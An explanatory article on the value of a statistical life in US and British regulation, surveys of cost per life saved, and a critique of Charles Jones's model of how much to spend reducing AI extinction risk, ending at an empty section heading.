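# The value of a statistical life and the limits of cost-benefit analysis for extinction risk

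## How regulators put a price on a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the total amount a group of people will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Government agencies use it in cost-benefit analysis, which compares a measure's costs and benefits in money, to decide whether to adopt the measure. A highway department chooses between a guardrail on one bend and traffic lights at a junction elsewhere, and a pollution regulator chooses how strict a limit to set. Safer options usually cost more, so at some point each agency decides, openly or by default, that the next reduction in risk is not worth its price. The VSL puts a number on that point. Some economists now apply the same number to far larger dangers, including possible human extinction from advanced artificial intelligence. Whether it is suitable for that purpose depends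 on how it works in ordinary cases.

In the United States, the practice rests mainly on presidential orders. Executive Order 12866 requires federal agencies to formally analyze the costs and benefits of any regulation likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more. According to *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a set of public answers from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental law that explicitly calls for such an analysis, and some provisions forbid it, including the Clean Air Act's provisions on air quality standards.

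### What the number means

EPA explains the VSL with an example. Suppose 100,000 people each face some risk of dying in the coming year, and a measure would lower each person's risk by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, that means one fewer death on average. Researchers ask each person how much he or she would pay for the reduction, and the average answer is $100. The group as a whole would then pay $100 × 100,000, or $10 million, to prevent one expected death. The same figure comes from dividing one person's payment by the reduction in that person's risk:

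VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a given reduction in risk. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing a given risk.

The $10 million in the example is the total price of many small changes in risk that add up to one death. Nobody pays that amount individually, and nobody knows which of the 100,000 people would have died. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and most people would give everything they own to save themselves or a child. EPA found the term "value of a statistical life" so easy to misread that it proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", measured in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units, a VSL of $10 million becomes $10 per micro-risk.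 The change would not have affected the underlying data or the total benefits of any policy.

British officials call the equivalent figure the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending and regulation, describes the VPF as the value of a small change in the probability of death and adds that it "is not the value of a life". The VPF is an average over representative samples of the population, and HM Treasury's guidance is that officials are not meant to apply it in an emergency or a rescue, where the people in danger are identifiable. HM Treasury justifies having a figure by arguing that leaving one out would amount to valuing human safety at zero.

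### Wages and surveys

Reductions in the risk of death have no direct market price, so economists infer one, mostly from the labour market. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 a year more, the workers who take it are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $10 million. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists use statistical methods to separate the premium for danger from the effects of factors such as education, experience and industry. They also look at what people pay for safety equipment, such as smoke detectors or optional safety features on cars.

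The main weakness of wage studies is that researchers rarely know the risk each worker faces. If an economist assigns the logging industry's average death rate to everyone in it, an office clerk gets the same risk as a logger, and such errors distort the estimated wage premium. EPA (2024), in the mortality risk appendix to its guidelines for economic analysis, concedes that the wage estimates behind its own figure may contain considerable measurement error. Workers also choose their jobs, so their wages may not show how people value risks they seldom choose, such as those from the air they breathe. Wage studies also cover only people who work, and Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) point out in *A Tale of the Tails* that regulators often have to price risks to the youngest and oldest people, for whom there are no wages to study.

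The alternative is a stated preference survey, in which researchers describe a reduction in risk and ask respondents what they would pay for it, as in EPA's example. Surveys can include retired people and cover risks other than workplace accidents, such as cancer or polluted water. However, respondents are answering a hypothetical question about a tiny probability, and they do not actually pay. HM Treasury warns that answers are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to rely on surveys only where there is no robust evidence from actual behaviour.

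Both methods deal with small risks. EPA says its regulations typically reduce a person's annual risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000, and it wants to know what people would pay for changes in roughly that range. The reduction in its example, 1 in 100,000, is a hundred times smaller than that upper limit. A price observed for such risks may not hold for much larger ones.

### Official values in 2026

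The US Department of Transportation (DOT) has the highest of the main American figures. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates each year, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, in effect since March 20, 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and DOT attributes the entire rise since then to inflation and growth in real incomes. Earlier increases also had other causes, such as the newer research that led DOT to adopt $5.8 million in 2008. The department began with $2.5 million in January 1993, according to Gribbin's *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008).

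The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses nearly the same value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, in 2025 dollars, for risk reductions that occur in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high value of $21.5 million. This threefold range reflects the state of knowledge better than the closeness of the two central figures does.

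EPA's December 2024 guidelines give a central estimate of $10.7 million, in 2022 dollars, for the value of a statistical life. DOT's figure for the same base year is $12.5 million. EPA derives its number from 26 estimates, 21 based on wages and five on surveys, in studies published between 1974 and 1991. The estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The wage estimates average about $11.7 million, nearly twice the survey average of about $6.2 million. EPA acknowledges that studies this old may reflect outdated incomes and attitudes to risk, but it is keeping the figure while it works on a replacement.

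Two decisions in 2026 narrowed the use of these values. EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. Resources for the Future (2026), a research institute in Washington, argued that the change contradicts EPA's guidelines, and noted that avoided deaths from these pollutants have made up most of the benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the VSL on February 24 and went back to its earlier method. Its reasons included weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation.

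HM Treasury refers officials to the Department for Transport's TAG data book, a collection of standard values, for the current British VPF.

### A guardrail, from cost to verdict

The costs and benefits of a safety measure usually fall in different years, so analysts use discounting to compare them. They divide a net benefit that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the annual discount rate, to get its present value. At 3 percent, $100 in twenty years has a present value of about $55.

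Until this autumn the British rate for the first thirty years of a project was 3.5 percent. HM Treasury built it up from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

*r* = δ + η*g* + *L*

Here δ is a preference for having well-being sooner, set at 0.5 percent. The growth rate of consumption per person, *g*, is 2 percent, and η, relative risk aversion, measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as consumption rises. With η at 1, the middle term lowers the value of an extra pound by 2 percent a year because people will be richer. The last term, *L*, adds 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study for HM Treasury, recommended a discount rate of 3 percent instead, combining a 2 percent risk-free rate with 1 percent for the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the wider economy. The government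 adopted the new headline rate in its Budget, as the University of York (2026) reported on November 5.

In the February 2026 edition of the Green Book, HM Treasury discounted effects on life and health at 1.5 percent a year instead of the usual 3.5 percent, on the ground that a year of life does not become less valuable as people grow richer. Freeman and Groom proposed converting each year's health effects into money and then discounting them like everything else. They noted that the two approaches give nearly the same answer if the money value of health grows at about 2 percent a year, since 3.5 percent less 2 percent is 1.5 percent.

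Another example is a guardrail on a rural bend, using DOT's VSL of $14.2 million and invented costs and crash figures. About 10,000 people regularly drive the road. The guardrail would cut each driver's annual risk of death by one in a million, preventing an expected 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century. The benefit is worth $14.20 a year per driver, or $142,000 a year in total. The guardrail costs $1.6 million to install and $10,000 a year to maintain, and it lasts twenty years.

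Without discounting, twenty years of benefits would come to $2.84 million. Discounting reduces that sum considerably, and the verdict turns on the rate. HHS publishes values for use with rates of 3 and 7 percent, and the same two rates give these results:

| Present value over twenty years | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | $2,113,000 | $1,504,000 |
| Installation | $1,600,000 | $1,600,000 |
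| Maintenance | $149,000 | $106,000 |
| Benefits minus costs | +$364,000 | −$202,000 |

The department should build the guardrail at a discount rate of 3 percent but not at 7 percent. The VSL matters as much as the rate, because with HHS's low value of $6.6 million the guardrail costs more than its benefits are worth even at 3 percent. In practice, an analyst would also count avoided injuries and car damage as benefits and increase the VSL over the twenty years. Kearsley increases it by 1.117 percent a year, in line with real earnings. That growth would raise the benefits at 7 percent to about $1.63 million, still less than the $1.71 million cost.

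The same inputs also give the implied cost per life saved, which is a measure's net cost divided by the number of deaths it is expected to prevent. It can be calculated without a VSL. For the guardrail, it is about $11.8 million if the analyst discounts future deaths at the same 3 percent rate as money. A department that builds the guardrail pays that much per death prevented, whatever its official VSL. Across real regulations, the implied cost per life saved varies far more than official VSLs do.

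A project can pass the test even if some people lose. The drivers on the bend are safer, while taxpayers across the state pay for it. EPA describes a favourable result as one in which the winners could in principle compensate the losers, and treats who wins and who loses as a separate question for policymakers.

### Three scales of harm

The guardrail meets the conditions under which economists estimated the VSL. People die on such roads one or two at a time, in unconnected crashes, and often enough that an engineer can estimate the rate from records. The risk to each driver is tiny, almost everyone who pays for the guardrail will be alive to benefit from it, and incomes and prices stay the same.

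Accidents that kill many people at once, such as an airliner crash or a dam failure, form a second scale of risk. The society around the victims survives and can compensate their families and change the rules. EPA lists eight features of a risk that affect how people perceive it, including whether it is voluntary and whether it is ordinary or catastrophic. It cautions that applying a VSL from one category of risk to another may introduce bias, but finds too little evidence to support a numerical adjustment for most of the eight features.

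The third is extinction, the death of all humans. It differs from even the worst catastrophe that leaves survivors, but multiplying expected deaths by the VSL does not reflect the difference. To illustrate statistical lives, the EPA Science Advisory Board, the agency's panel of outside experts, used a one-in-a-million reduction in the average American's yearly risk of death, which amounts to 310 statistical lives in a population of 310 million. At DOT's current VSL, they are worth about $4.4 billion. Removing a one-in-a-million chance that a single event kills all 310 million people also prevents 310 expected deaths, so the usual calculation gives the same $4.4 billion. Applying the calculation to all of humanity changes only the population figure.

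British guidance may come to treat very large changes separately. Freeman and Groom advised HM Treasury to analyse the welfare effects of the largest, non-marginal projects explicitly, and not to rely on a standard schedule of discount rates for them. A change is non-marginal if it is large enough to alter the wealth, risk or prices that analysts used to value it. Freeman and Groom had in mind projects such as nuclear decommissioning, which, unlike extinction, leave in place the economy and the people whose choices are used to estimate the VSL.

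## Why the implied cost of saving a life varies so widely

The main American agencies use VSLs that are within about 20 percent of one another for the same base year, but the cost per death prevented under federal rules has differed by a factor of a thousand or more. Economists have argued for forty years over what this variation in cost means.

The same rule can have different implied costs per life saved, depending on which benefits an analyst counts. Suppose a rule on factory machinery costs employers $60 million a year and prevents eight deaths, which implies a cost of $7.5 million per life saved. If the rule also saves $10 million a year in broken equipment, the net cost falls to $50 million. It may also prevent 100 injuries serious enough to put a worker in hospital. An analyst who counts 50 such injuries as equal to one death will find that the rule saves the equivalent of ten lives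 at $5 million each, a third less than the first estimate.

### The surveys

John Morrall, in *A Review of the Record*, used that weight of 50 injuries to one death when he ranked 44 federal rules by cost per life saved in 1986. Morrall was an economist at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Most of his data came from the agencies' own estimates at the time of each decision. Where an agency had relied on the highest of several risk estimates, he substituted a middle or more reliable one, and he often cut an assumed 100 percent reduction in accidents to something like 50 percent. He discounted costs and deaths alike at 10 percent a year. These are his results per life saved, in 1984 dollars:

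| Rules | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 26 | $2 million | $23 million |
| Proposed | 10 | $10 million | $9.1 billion |
| Rejected | 8 | $289 million | $400 million |
| Safety (final and proposed) | 17 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Cancer (final and proposed) | 19 | $37.6 million | $4.8 billion |

Two proposals at the bottom of the list produce the enormous mean for proposed rules. One, a workplace limit on formaldehyde, would have cost $72 billion per life saved. Final rules also vary widely: even without the costliest of them, a workplace limit on arsenic cost nearly 1,000 times as much per life saved as a requirement for collapsible steering columns in cars. Morrall estimated that the government could save 2,000 lives by spending $1 billion on more safety rules like those in his sample, but 27 by spending it on more cancer rules. He also collected 16 studies of what individuals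 pay to reduce their own risk, which gave values between $400,000 and $9.7 million per life, and concluded that about half of the final rules were worth their cost.

OMB found a similar range in 1992. According to a footnote in Pratt and Zeckhauser's *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (1996), the cost per premature death averted ran from $0.1 million to $107 million for hazards that killed at least one in 1,000 of the people exposed, and was substantially higher for some rules on rarer hazards.

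The broadest survey, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), went beyond regulation. It gathered published estimates for 587 measures, including vaccinations, advice on giving up smoking, car safety features and limits on toxic chemicals. It calculated the cost per year of life saved, which gives more weight to preventing a child's death than an eighty-year-old's. Some measures saved more money than they cost, but the median cost was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for toxin control.

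In a follow-up study of 185 of these measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money differently, or save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion less. Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In 2001 he became head of the OMB office that reviews regulations.

### Rules that nobody adopted

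Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, found in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that EPA had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up study. Nine of the ten most expensive measures in the larger survey were toxin controls, and no regulator had adopted any of the nine. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never been formally proposed. No money was being spent on these unadopted measures, so none could be moved from them to a better use.

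Tengs replied in testimony to the Senate that the study had assumed zero uptake for only 20 of the 185 measures. She said that, according to experts her team had interviewed, controls that EPA never required might still have had some uptake. Heinzerling answered that the study must then have assumed partial uptake of at least 59 controls that EPA never issued, and that firms were unlikely to adopt such expensive measures voluntarily. Her objection seriously weakens the estimate of 60,200 lives, which depends on how much money people were actually spending. It weakens the medians less, since an analyst can estimate what a measure would cost whether or not anyone adopts it. But the medians then describe the options that analysts studied, not the ones regulators chose. Morrall's figures suggest that agencies turned down many of the worst options, because the median rejected rule cost more than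 100 times as much per life saved as the median final rule.

Heinzerling also objected that the surveys leave out most of the benefits of environmental rules. A limit on a toxic chemical may prevent nerve damage, infertility and harm to wildlife as well as cancer, but cancer deaths are often the only benefit that analysts can quantify. Tengs and her colleagues acknowledged the omission but did not correct for it. Morrall corrected for non-fatal injuries and illnesses, but only those the agencies had already counted. The omission matters little for a rule that mainly prevents deaths, such as a seat-belt requirement, but it could account for most of the apparent waste in a limit on lead or mercury.

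Richard Parker, another law professor, criticised the same studies in *Grading the Government*, calling them "regulatory scorecards". Morrall defended his work in *Saving Lives* (2003), arguing that most of the specific criticisms rested on mistakes and misrepresentations. He extended his list to 76 rules issued between 1967 and 2001 and still found wide differences in cost per life saved. Rules on accidents and heart disease remained cheaper by this measure than rules on cancer.

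### Deaths in the distant future

Cancer often develops decades after exposure, so discounting makes rules against carcinogens look more expensive. Suppose the machinery rule had instead removed a carcinogen from factories and saved ten lives twenty years after the money was spent. The cost per life saved would rise from $5 million to $9 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, and to $33.6 million at Morrall's 10 percent. Graham explained in 2007 that OMB's practice was to ask for results at both 3 and 7 percent.

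Heinzerling rejects any discounting of lives. She argues that a person who dies of cancer in thirty years loses a whole life, and that a life cannot earn interest in a bank. She points out that at the 5 percent rate in Tengs and Graham's study, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. At that rate, they count for about a fortieth of one death.

Tengs defended discounting with an argument known as the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If money earns interest but a life saved later counts as much as a life saved now, waiting is always better, because the same money will save more lives next year. The government would then put off all life-saving spending forever. Heinzerling answers that the cost of saving a life may rise as fast as the money grows, and that money banked today cannot undo exposure to a carcinogen that has already happened.

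In an earlier article, Heinzerling had re-examined Morrall's list of 44 rules. According to John Donohue's *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, about 22 of them cost more than they were worth by Morrall's figures. Heinzerling's corrections for rules withdrawn or never adopted, and for Morrall's departures from agency estimates, reduced that number to 11, and a discount rate of zero reduced it to 2. Donohue thinks she would have made a major contribution by arguing for a lower but still positive rate, and that a rate of zero exaggerates the value of regulation as much as Morrall's figures may have understated it.

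Whether nine of the eleven remaining rules pass a cost-benefit test therefore depends on the discount rate, but the rate cannot explain the whole spread in the cost per life saved. At 10 percent, delay alone would produce a thousandfold difference only if about 72 years passed between the spending and the deaths prevented, which is longer than most people live after they start work.

### Laws, prices and fears

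Some of the spread comes from differences between laws. Morrall noted that safety statutes usually require rules to be "reasonable" or "practicable", while health statutes often require absolute or nearly absolute protection. His examples included parts of the Clean Air Act and the Delaney clause, which bars food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. An agency that is not allowed to weigh costs has no reason to stop regulating when they become high. The Food and Drug Administration once proposed to ban a cosmetic colouring, Orange No. 17, to remove a calculated risk of death of 1 in 10 billion, which would have saved one life in 2,000 years.

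Congress can also order a particular measure whatever it costs. In 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, it required railroads to install positive train control, which automatically stops a train before certain kinds of crash. The Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the resulting rule would cost about twenty times as much as its benefits were worth. With a VSL of about $6 million at the time, this implies a cost of very roughly $120 million for each life saved or other benefit of equal value.

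Differences in the official value of a life once explained more of the variation than they do now. Vaupel (1981) reviewed policy studies that valued lives at anything from $55,000 to $7 million. Most of them used the earnings a person would lose by dying, which gives little weight to children and retired people, and only seven used willingness to pay alone. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on how they work, reported that agencies with an explicit figure were converging on $1 million to $2 million. Other agencies refused to state a figure, though anyone could infer one from the cost of their rules. A twofold or threefold difference in the VSL can explain little of a thousandfold spread in implied costs.

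Cautious risk estimates can explain more of the variation. If an agency overestimates a risk tenfold, a rule that appears to cost $5 million per life saved really costs $50 million. Morrall believed that agencies routinely overestimated cancer risks, which they often have to extrapolate from animals given high doses. He thought they did so much less for accidents, where they can count deaths. He could correct only the most obvious cases, so he thought his figures understated the difference in cost between safety rules and cancer rules. Heinzerling points to errors in the other direction. Most studies of exposed people cover white male workers, who are relatively healthy, and children or the elderly may be more vulnerable to the same dose.

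Public dread also increases spending on particular hazards. Morrall suspected that a "fear of cancer" lay behind the most expensive rules. Pratt and Zeckhauser presume that the political process, the regulatory process or both greatly overestimate the smallest risks. Whether this spending is a mistake depends on why people dread the hazard. If they believe that a chemical kills 100 people a year when it kills one, the government should correct them. If they know the numbers and would still pay more to avoid dying of cancer than to avoid dying in a car crash, then willingness to pay, the basis of the VSL, supports spending more to prevent cancer deaths. A rule's implied cost is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

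### Gross disproportion and the price of radiation

British safety law deliberately requires some measures that cost more than their benefits are worth. Employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the courts have interpreted to mean that they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Engineers call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, suggested that costs could reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice the benefits for low risks to the public, and ten times the benefits for high risks to the public. At the ten-times ratio, employers must adopt a measure that prevents one expected death until it costs ten times the VPF.

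The margin serves reasonable purposes by protecting people who did not choose the risk from an employer who would save money by leaving it in place, and by allowing for errors in the estimates. However, no statute defines it, and not every judge accepts it. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, reports that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law.

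American nuclear regulators put an explicit price on radiation. In 1995 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the value of avoiding one person-rem at $2,000, up from $1,000. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and one person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. The NRC multiplied a VSL of $3 million by the chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer or equivalent harm:

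$3,000,000 × 0.00073 = $2,190, rounded to $2,000

The NRC (2022) later updated the figure and set out a method for keeping it current. Multiplying DOT's present VSL of $14.2 million by the 1995 risk estimate gives about $10,400.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the cost of very low radiation limits. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a target dose to the public of 0.02 millisieverts (0.002 rem) a year from a nuclear site. At the NRC's 1995 risk estimate, that dose carries a risk of about 1.5 in a million, and removing it would be worth about $21 a year to each person at DOT's VSL. If a hypothetical power station spent $1 million a year to remove that dose for 10,000 neighbours, it would prevent about 0.015 deaths a year, at an implied cost of roughly $68 million per life saved. Even a tenfold margin for gross disproportion would not justify a cost much higher than that.

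In November 2025 a British government review, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), concluded that regulators often demand costly measures out of proportion to the risk. It described the United Kingdom as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. In its March 2026 response, *Building our nuclear nation*, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, consulting by the summer and settling any changes by the end of 2026. It also promised an expert panel on how the industry interprets tolerable risk.

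The government called the 0.02 millisievert target overly conservative, since the average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. It complained that the target leads to safety upgrades with no health benefit. But it is keeping the linear no-threshold model, the international standard under which harm is proportional to dose down to zero. Under that model, every reduction in dose has some health benefit. The better argument against an upgrade is that it costs too much for the dose it removes, which requires a price on dose such as the NRC's.

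### Leaving the price out

In January 2026, EPA stopped assigning a money value to the health benefits, including lives saved, of reducing fine particles and ozone, where such values had mattered most. It announced the change in a rule on combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity. EPA argued that its earlier values had conveyed more confidence than the science supported, and said it would keep estimating emissions until it trusted the models enough to value their effects. Critics expect air pollution to get worse. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, quotes Mary Rice, a professor of respiratory health at Harvard, who worries about what the change could mean for people's health.

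A hypothetical pollution limit that costs industry $500 million a year and prevents 200 deaths has an implied cost of $2.5 million per life saved. At EPA's VSL of $10.7 million, its benefits come to $2.14 billion, more than four times the cost. Under the new practice, the official comparison would include the $500 million cost but give no dollar value for the deaths prevented. Anyone could still calculate the implied cost per life saved if someone estimated the number of deaths prevented.

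The uncertainty that EPA cites is real, but HHS deals with uncertainty by publishing a low and a high VSL, and EPA could do the same with its estimates of deaths. Omitting the figure treats the benefit as zero, which is outside the range that the evidence supports. EPA has also left benefits out of a much larger total. Trump administration officials said that ending limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* (McDonald, 2026) found that this figure included none of the limits' benefits, and that by one of EPA's own calculations, ending the limits could cost billions.

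### How much of the spread is waste

Part of the spread comes from analysts disagreeing about the same measure. Heinzerling found that Tengs and her colleagues had listed some measures twice, with estimates from different studies. The estimated cost of controlling arsenic from glass factories was $2.3 million per year of life saved in one study and $51 million in another. The two estimates for banning a type of foam insulation were $11,000 and $220,000. The estimates in each pair differ by a factor of about twenty, so a gap of that size between two different rules is weak evidence that one of them is a worse use of money.

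A rule's average cost per life saved can also hide large differences between the places it covers. Morrall described a proposed rule on explosive dust in grain elevators, which are tall buildings for storing grain. Most of the lives saved would have been at large export terminals, while most of the cost would have fallen on small country elevators. The rule looked reasonable as a whole, but extending it to the small elevators would have cost far more per life saved than the average. Two rules with the same average can therefore differ greatly in what a stricter or looser version would achieve.

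After these allowances, some of the spread still looks like waste. EPA's standards for waste at active uranium mines cost 177 times as much per life saved as its limit on chloroform and related chemicals in drinking water. EPA issued both rules to prevent cancer, so neither a special dread of cancer nor a different official VSL explains the difference. Omitted benefits or a faulty estimate might explain some of it, but probably not all of it. If the estimates are even roughly right, regulators could have saved more people for the same money by loosening the mine standards and setting a stricter limit on some hazard that costs less to reduce.

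Abolishing the expensive rules would not necessarily save anyone. When a government drops a limit on arsenic, the money goes back to smelting companies, their customers and their shareholders, and none of them has to spend it on vaccinations. Tengs and Graham's 60,200 lives would be saved only if someone moved the money to more cost-effective programs. The surveys are therefore better evidence for choosing new rules than for deciding which old ones to repeal.

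### Choosing a precedent for AI

Anyone who wants to put a price on expected deaths from AI can use an official VSL or the costs per life saved that regulators have imposed in practice. Those costs vary so widely that they can support almost any answer. A $1 billion programme of AI safety research would have to prevent 10,000 expected deaths to match the cheapest rule in OMB's 1992 range, but only about nine to match the most expensive. An advocate of heavy spending can cite nuclear power or asteroid defence, and an opponent can cite steering columns. Neither example shows what a life is worth, because each figure also depends on a particular statute, discount rate and estimate of risk.

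The official VSL is a better starting point than the implied cost of saving a life in nuclear safety, since it comes from what people pay to reduce their own small risks. The high nuclear figures already reflect a cautious model of radiation and, in Britain, a deliberate margin for error. An analyst who multiplied one of them by a deliberately pessimistic probability of an AI disaster would count the same caution twice.

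## What the standard calculation gives for AI extinction risk

Multiplying an official VSL by even a small chance of extinction gives a very large sum. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent risk that advanced AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000

On these figures, each American should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove the risk, which is more than U.S. GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones, an economist at Stanford, cautions that GDP is an annual amount, while the $100,000 would remove a risk to the rest of a person's life, perhaps forty years or more. If people will face the danger only once, in the next ten or twenty years, they can spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

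The argument assumes only a price that regulators already apply to guardrails, a probability well below the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, and no value for people not yet born. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar figure with a different model. At a risk of 1 percent, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid extinction, whereas actual spending on AI safety is close to zero percent of world GDP.

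Both figures are prices for eliminating the risk entirely, and that option isn't available. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the simple multiplication "incomplete" because it leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, which his model includes.

### Jones's model

One representative person has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability *p*(*x*) or survives. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

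*u*(*c*) + (1 − *p*(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is well-being from consumption during the period, *V* is well-being over the rest of life if there is one, and β discounts the future. Spending should rise until the last dollar taken from consumption costs as much well-being as it adds by making survival more likely. With *s* for the share of income spent, Jones rearranges that condition to get:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

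Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. At $10 million, it is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year. Jones tries an effectiveness of 0.01, which he considers low, and a risk of 1 percent. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP could be worthwhile.

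That leaves open how the risk responds to money as spending grows. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and each further year's GDP halves what is left of that part. The danger arrives after ten years, relative risk aversion (η) is 2, and the discount rate is about 1 percent a year. Jones then solves for the best level of spending and changes one input at a time:

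| Case | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after twenty years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
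| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100 percent, and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year and was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. When the starting risk ranged up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent. Jones presented the same simulation results in August 2025, and the abstract of the published chapter repeats the main claims.

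In a third of the main simulations, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones's rule of thumb is that spending nothing is best when the product of three numbers is below 1. The first is the value of eliminating the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. The second is the fraction of that removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and the third is the number of years before the danger arrives. In the baseline, the product is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10, or 3. With a starting risk of 0.1 percent, it is 0.3, so the best policy is to spend nothing.

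### Ten years of costs

The model's spending shares are too high for its own inputs. At a VSL of $10 million, removing the whole 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, or about 12 percent of income each year for ten years. In the baseline result, people pay 15.8 percent of income each year, about $134,000 each over the decade, to cut the risk by a third, from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At the same VSL, that reduction is worth about $33,000, a quarter of what they pay.

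The discrepancy arises because Jones uses inconsistent units. He measures spending as a share of income over the whole period, so one year's GDP counts as a tenth of the total when the period is ten years, but he measures the value of life in multiples of a single year's consumption. The model therefore includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. His equation and inputs reproduce the published shares for periods of five, ten and twenty years only if the units are left inconsistent.

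The factor of 10 in his rule of thumb has the same origin. Eliminating the risk is worth 60 percent of a year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half the risk, so the benefits would be worth 30 percent of the cost. Even the first dollars, which do the most good, would return only about 40 cents each, so the best spending at Jones's baseline is zero once all ten years of costs are included. His simulation averages contain the same mismatch, so they are also too high.

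The shorter formula has a similar problem. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* rewrites it in dollars as effectiveness times $100,000. At an effectiveness of 0.01, that is $1,000 a person, which is 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, or 0.18 percent a year when spread over ten years.

This correction weakens the case for spending a tenth of GDP on a 1 percent risk, but spending large sums can still be worthwhile. In the corrected model, some spending is worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the survey medians that Jones cites, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

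The baseline is also very pessimistic about how much the first dollars would reduce the risk. It assumes that spending an entire year of American output, some $29 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and that the first billion dollars would help little more than the thousandth billion. Research usually runs into diminishing returns much sooner, because the best ideas and people get funding first. If this is true of AI safety research, a modest budget could achieve far more per dollar than the baseline implies.

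By May 2026, Jones was calling a smaller figure, $100 billion or a third of 1 percent of US GDP, "easy to justify". Spending that much every year for ten years would cost each American about $3,000. At $10 million a life, the spending would break even if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, or 3 percent of a 1 percent risk. That is a much easier target, though no one has measured whether safety research can reach it.

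### The Covid-19 comparison

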